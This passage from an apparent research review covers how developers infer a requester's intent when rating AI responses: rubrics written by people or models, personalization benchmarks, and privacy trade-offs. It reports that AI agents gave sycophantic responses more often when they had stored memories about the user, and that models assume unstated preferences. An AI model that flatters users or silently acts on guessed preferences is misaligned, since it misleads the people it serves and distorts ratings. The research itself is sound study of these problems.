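Judging by the scores, about a quarter of the requests contained new information. In one conversation, the assistant polished an email asking for a training session, and the requester then wanted to add that the session could be held during the team's regular Monday meeting. No rater could have marked the first draft down for omitting the meeting, because it hadn't come up yet.

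The other requests, such as making a text shorter or correcting an error, needed no new facts, but the best model still missed 43% of them. It matched 66% of requests for a single change but only 13% of those for three or more. A rater would probably have similar trouble imagining everything a requester would want to change.

Kikuta also trained a second model to predict when the guesses would be right. With a strict threshold, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's suggestions that included the real request rose from 47% to 62%, but the system made 72% fewer suggestions and lost 63% of the correct ones. Developers could use a similar filter for ratings and ask the requester only when a model is unlikely to guess what they want. However, the benchmark includes only people who asked for a change, so it doesn't cover those who were satisfied or gave up.

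### Can requesters supply the scoring guide?

Requesters can also tell a judge directly what to look for. In *iRULER* (2026), people write their own rubric, or scoring guide, and an automated judge applies it to their writing. Seeing the rubric applied to real text helped participants find flaws in their criteria and describe the scoring levels more clearly. This approach makes use of criteria drift, because people can revise their criteria as they learn what they want. Writing and revising a rubric takes effort, so the approach suits a long project better than a quick question.

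A language model can write the rubric instead, but the results depend heavily on which criteria it chooses. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared six human-written checks with twelve model-generated ones. Judges caught every flawed report with either list, but they passed 95.8% of the correct reports with the human checks and only 4.2% with the generated ones. Changing the judge or the format of the checks made little difference. Without a checklist, the judges passed every correct report, but one of them also passed every report with a missing finding, because it hadn't been told to check for completeness.

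Clarifying a vague rubric doesn't bring it closer to what people want unless their views inform the changes. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified rubrics without human ratings. This increased automated judges' agreement with each other, but not their agreement with people.

Some researchers infer a rubric from the requester's history. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, trained a model to read a person's past writing and propose criteria that capture their style. The system keeps only the criteria that all the sampled past texts satisfy. Training then rewards criteria that score the person's own next text above AI imitations of it.

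| Kind of text | The person's own texts that met every criterion | Best AI imitations that did |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% |

The margins are small, but without the extra training the same model's margins were between −1.2 and +0.1 points. A larger problem is that the test measures whether a text resembles what the person would write. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter may want it to sound better than their own writing, and such a letter would score lower on this rubric. Nobody in the study was asked which texts they preferred.

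*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models became less accurate when given a person's raw interaction history. Its alternative is to have a planning model infer from that history the criteria for the current request, and give the reward model only those criteria.

A requester's past choices can help too. In a test by Pitis and colleagues, GPT-4 made choices while playing five invented people, then wrote a profile of each person from some of those choices. The trained reward model used the profile to predict the rest. Its accuracy was 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with a profile based on two choices, 76.2% with one based on 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. However, real people are less consistent than GPT-4 was in these roles.

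### What if the inferred intent is wrong?

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses the term "epistemic overreach" for building a response around an assumed preference without saying that it is assumed. It also tests for advice that suits "the person the user used to be" and for questions the user has already answered.

Liu and colleagues include a case of overreach in PERSEVALBENCH. A parent planning a child's birthday says budget is not a concern, but once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas. A response that recommends cheap options uses a real fact to contradict what the parent has just said. In another case, a woman with severe social anxiety needs an urgent appointment with a dermatologist and can only manage private, one-to-one sessions. She had once said she would like a female practitioner "if possible". Everything the response assumes about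 her is true, but it gives this preference too much weight by making it the main criterion.

Stored facts about a user can distort a response even when they are irrelevant to the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user who wanted to buy something for a moody cat. The assistant had stored that the user likes a lively home full of guests, and words related to that preference became much more likely to appear in its response.

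Knowing what someone believes can also make a model too agreeable. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that AI agents gave sycophantic responses in 19.3% of tests without stored memories and in roughly 37.5–44.9% with them. If an AI judge is affected in the same way, giving it more information about the requester could lead it to rate flattering responses more highly.

Treating a guess about the requester as a fact can lead a system to choose a worse answer. Suppose an answer about antibiotics is worth 1 if it is tailored to the reader, 0 if it is tailored to someone else, and 0.7 if it is generic. From earlier conversations, the system infers with 60% confidence that the requester is a pharmacist. A technical answer for pharmacists then has an expected value of 0.6, so the generic answer is better. Asking first is better still, with a value of 0.9 if asking subtracts 0.1. Sending the technical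 answer without asking is best only above 90% confidence.

The same mistake can make ratings inaccurate. A rater who reads "the requester is a pharmacist" will mark down the generic answer, even though it was the best the system could give without asking. Raters should therefore know whether the requester stated a fact or a model inferred it, and how confident the model was.

Requesters can also check the inference themselves. This helps because two options usually differ in several ways, so a choice between them doesn't show which difference decided it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) inferred people's preferences from their choices and described them in plain language. In experiments on moral dilemmas (450 people) and films (449 people), participants could correct the description, and their corrections made predictions of their other choices more accurate.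 But people can misdescribe their own preferences, as the GATE participant did with email addresses, so a correction is strong evidence but not proof.

### How do the methods compare?

No study has tested all of these methods on the same requests, so the table compares their likely costs and risks, not their accuracy.

| Method | Cost to the developer | Burden on the requester | Privacy | How the intent can go wrong |
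|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | A few extra model calls | One reply | The requester chooses what to reveal | The model never thinks of the right question |
| Interview | Low | About five minutes | Answers may reveal more than the requester expects | People misdescribe what they want |
| Guessed context | Very low | None | Needs no personal data | The guess reflects the model's idea of a typical requester |
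| Simulated later turns | Many simulated conversations | None | Needs no personal data | Simulated requesters differ from real ones |
| Real outcomes | High, with long delays | Low | Requires tracking after the conversation | Something else caused the outcome |
| Follow-ups and edits | Low, since the data already exist | None beyond normal use | Requires keeping conversations | Silence or politeness looks like approval |
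| Requester's own rubric | Low | High | The requester chooses what to reveal | The criteria are incomplete or change |
| Rubric from history | Moderate | None | Requires a long personal record | Old or irrelevant preferences carry over |

The methods that require the least from requesters tend either to collect the most data about them or to rely on guesses. Privacy matters more for ratings than for ordinary use, because the context may go to a contractor as well as to the model. Li and colleagues also warn that a few answers can predict personal characteristics someone never mentioned. A developer could reduce the risk by passing on only the information needed for the rating. For the coffee question, a rater needs to know that the requester has high blood pressure, but not their name, age or other conditions.

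Developers building datasets of ratings could invite requesters to add a sentence about what they want the response for. In the film-recommendation study, raters agreed most about relevance when they saw, in the requester's own words, what the requester was looking for. An optional sentence would take seconds to write, and developers wouldn't need a long record of past conversations. Requesters who wrote one might have more complicated needs than those who didn't, so developers couldn't assume that the results applied to everyone.
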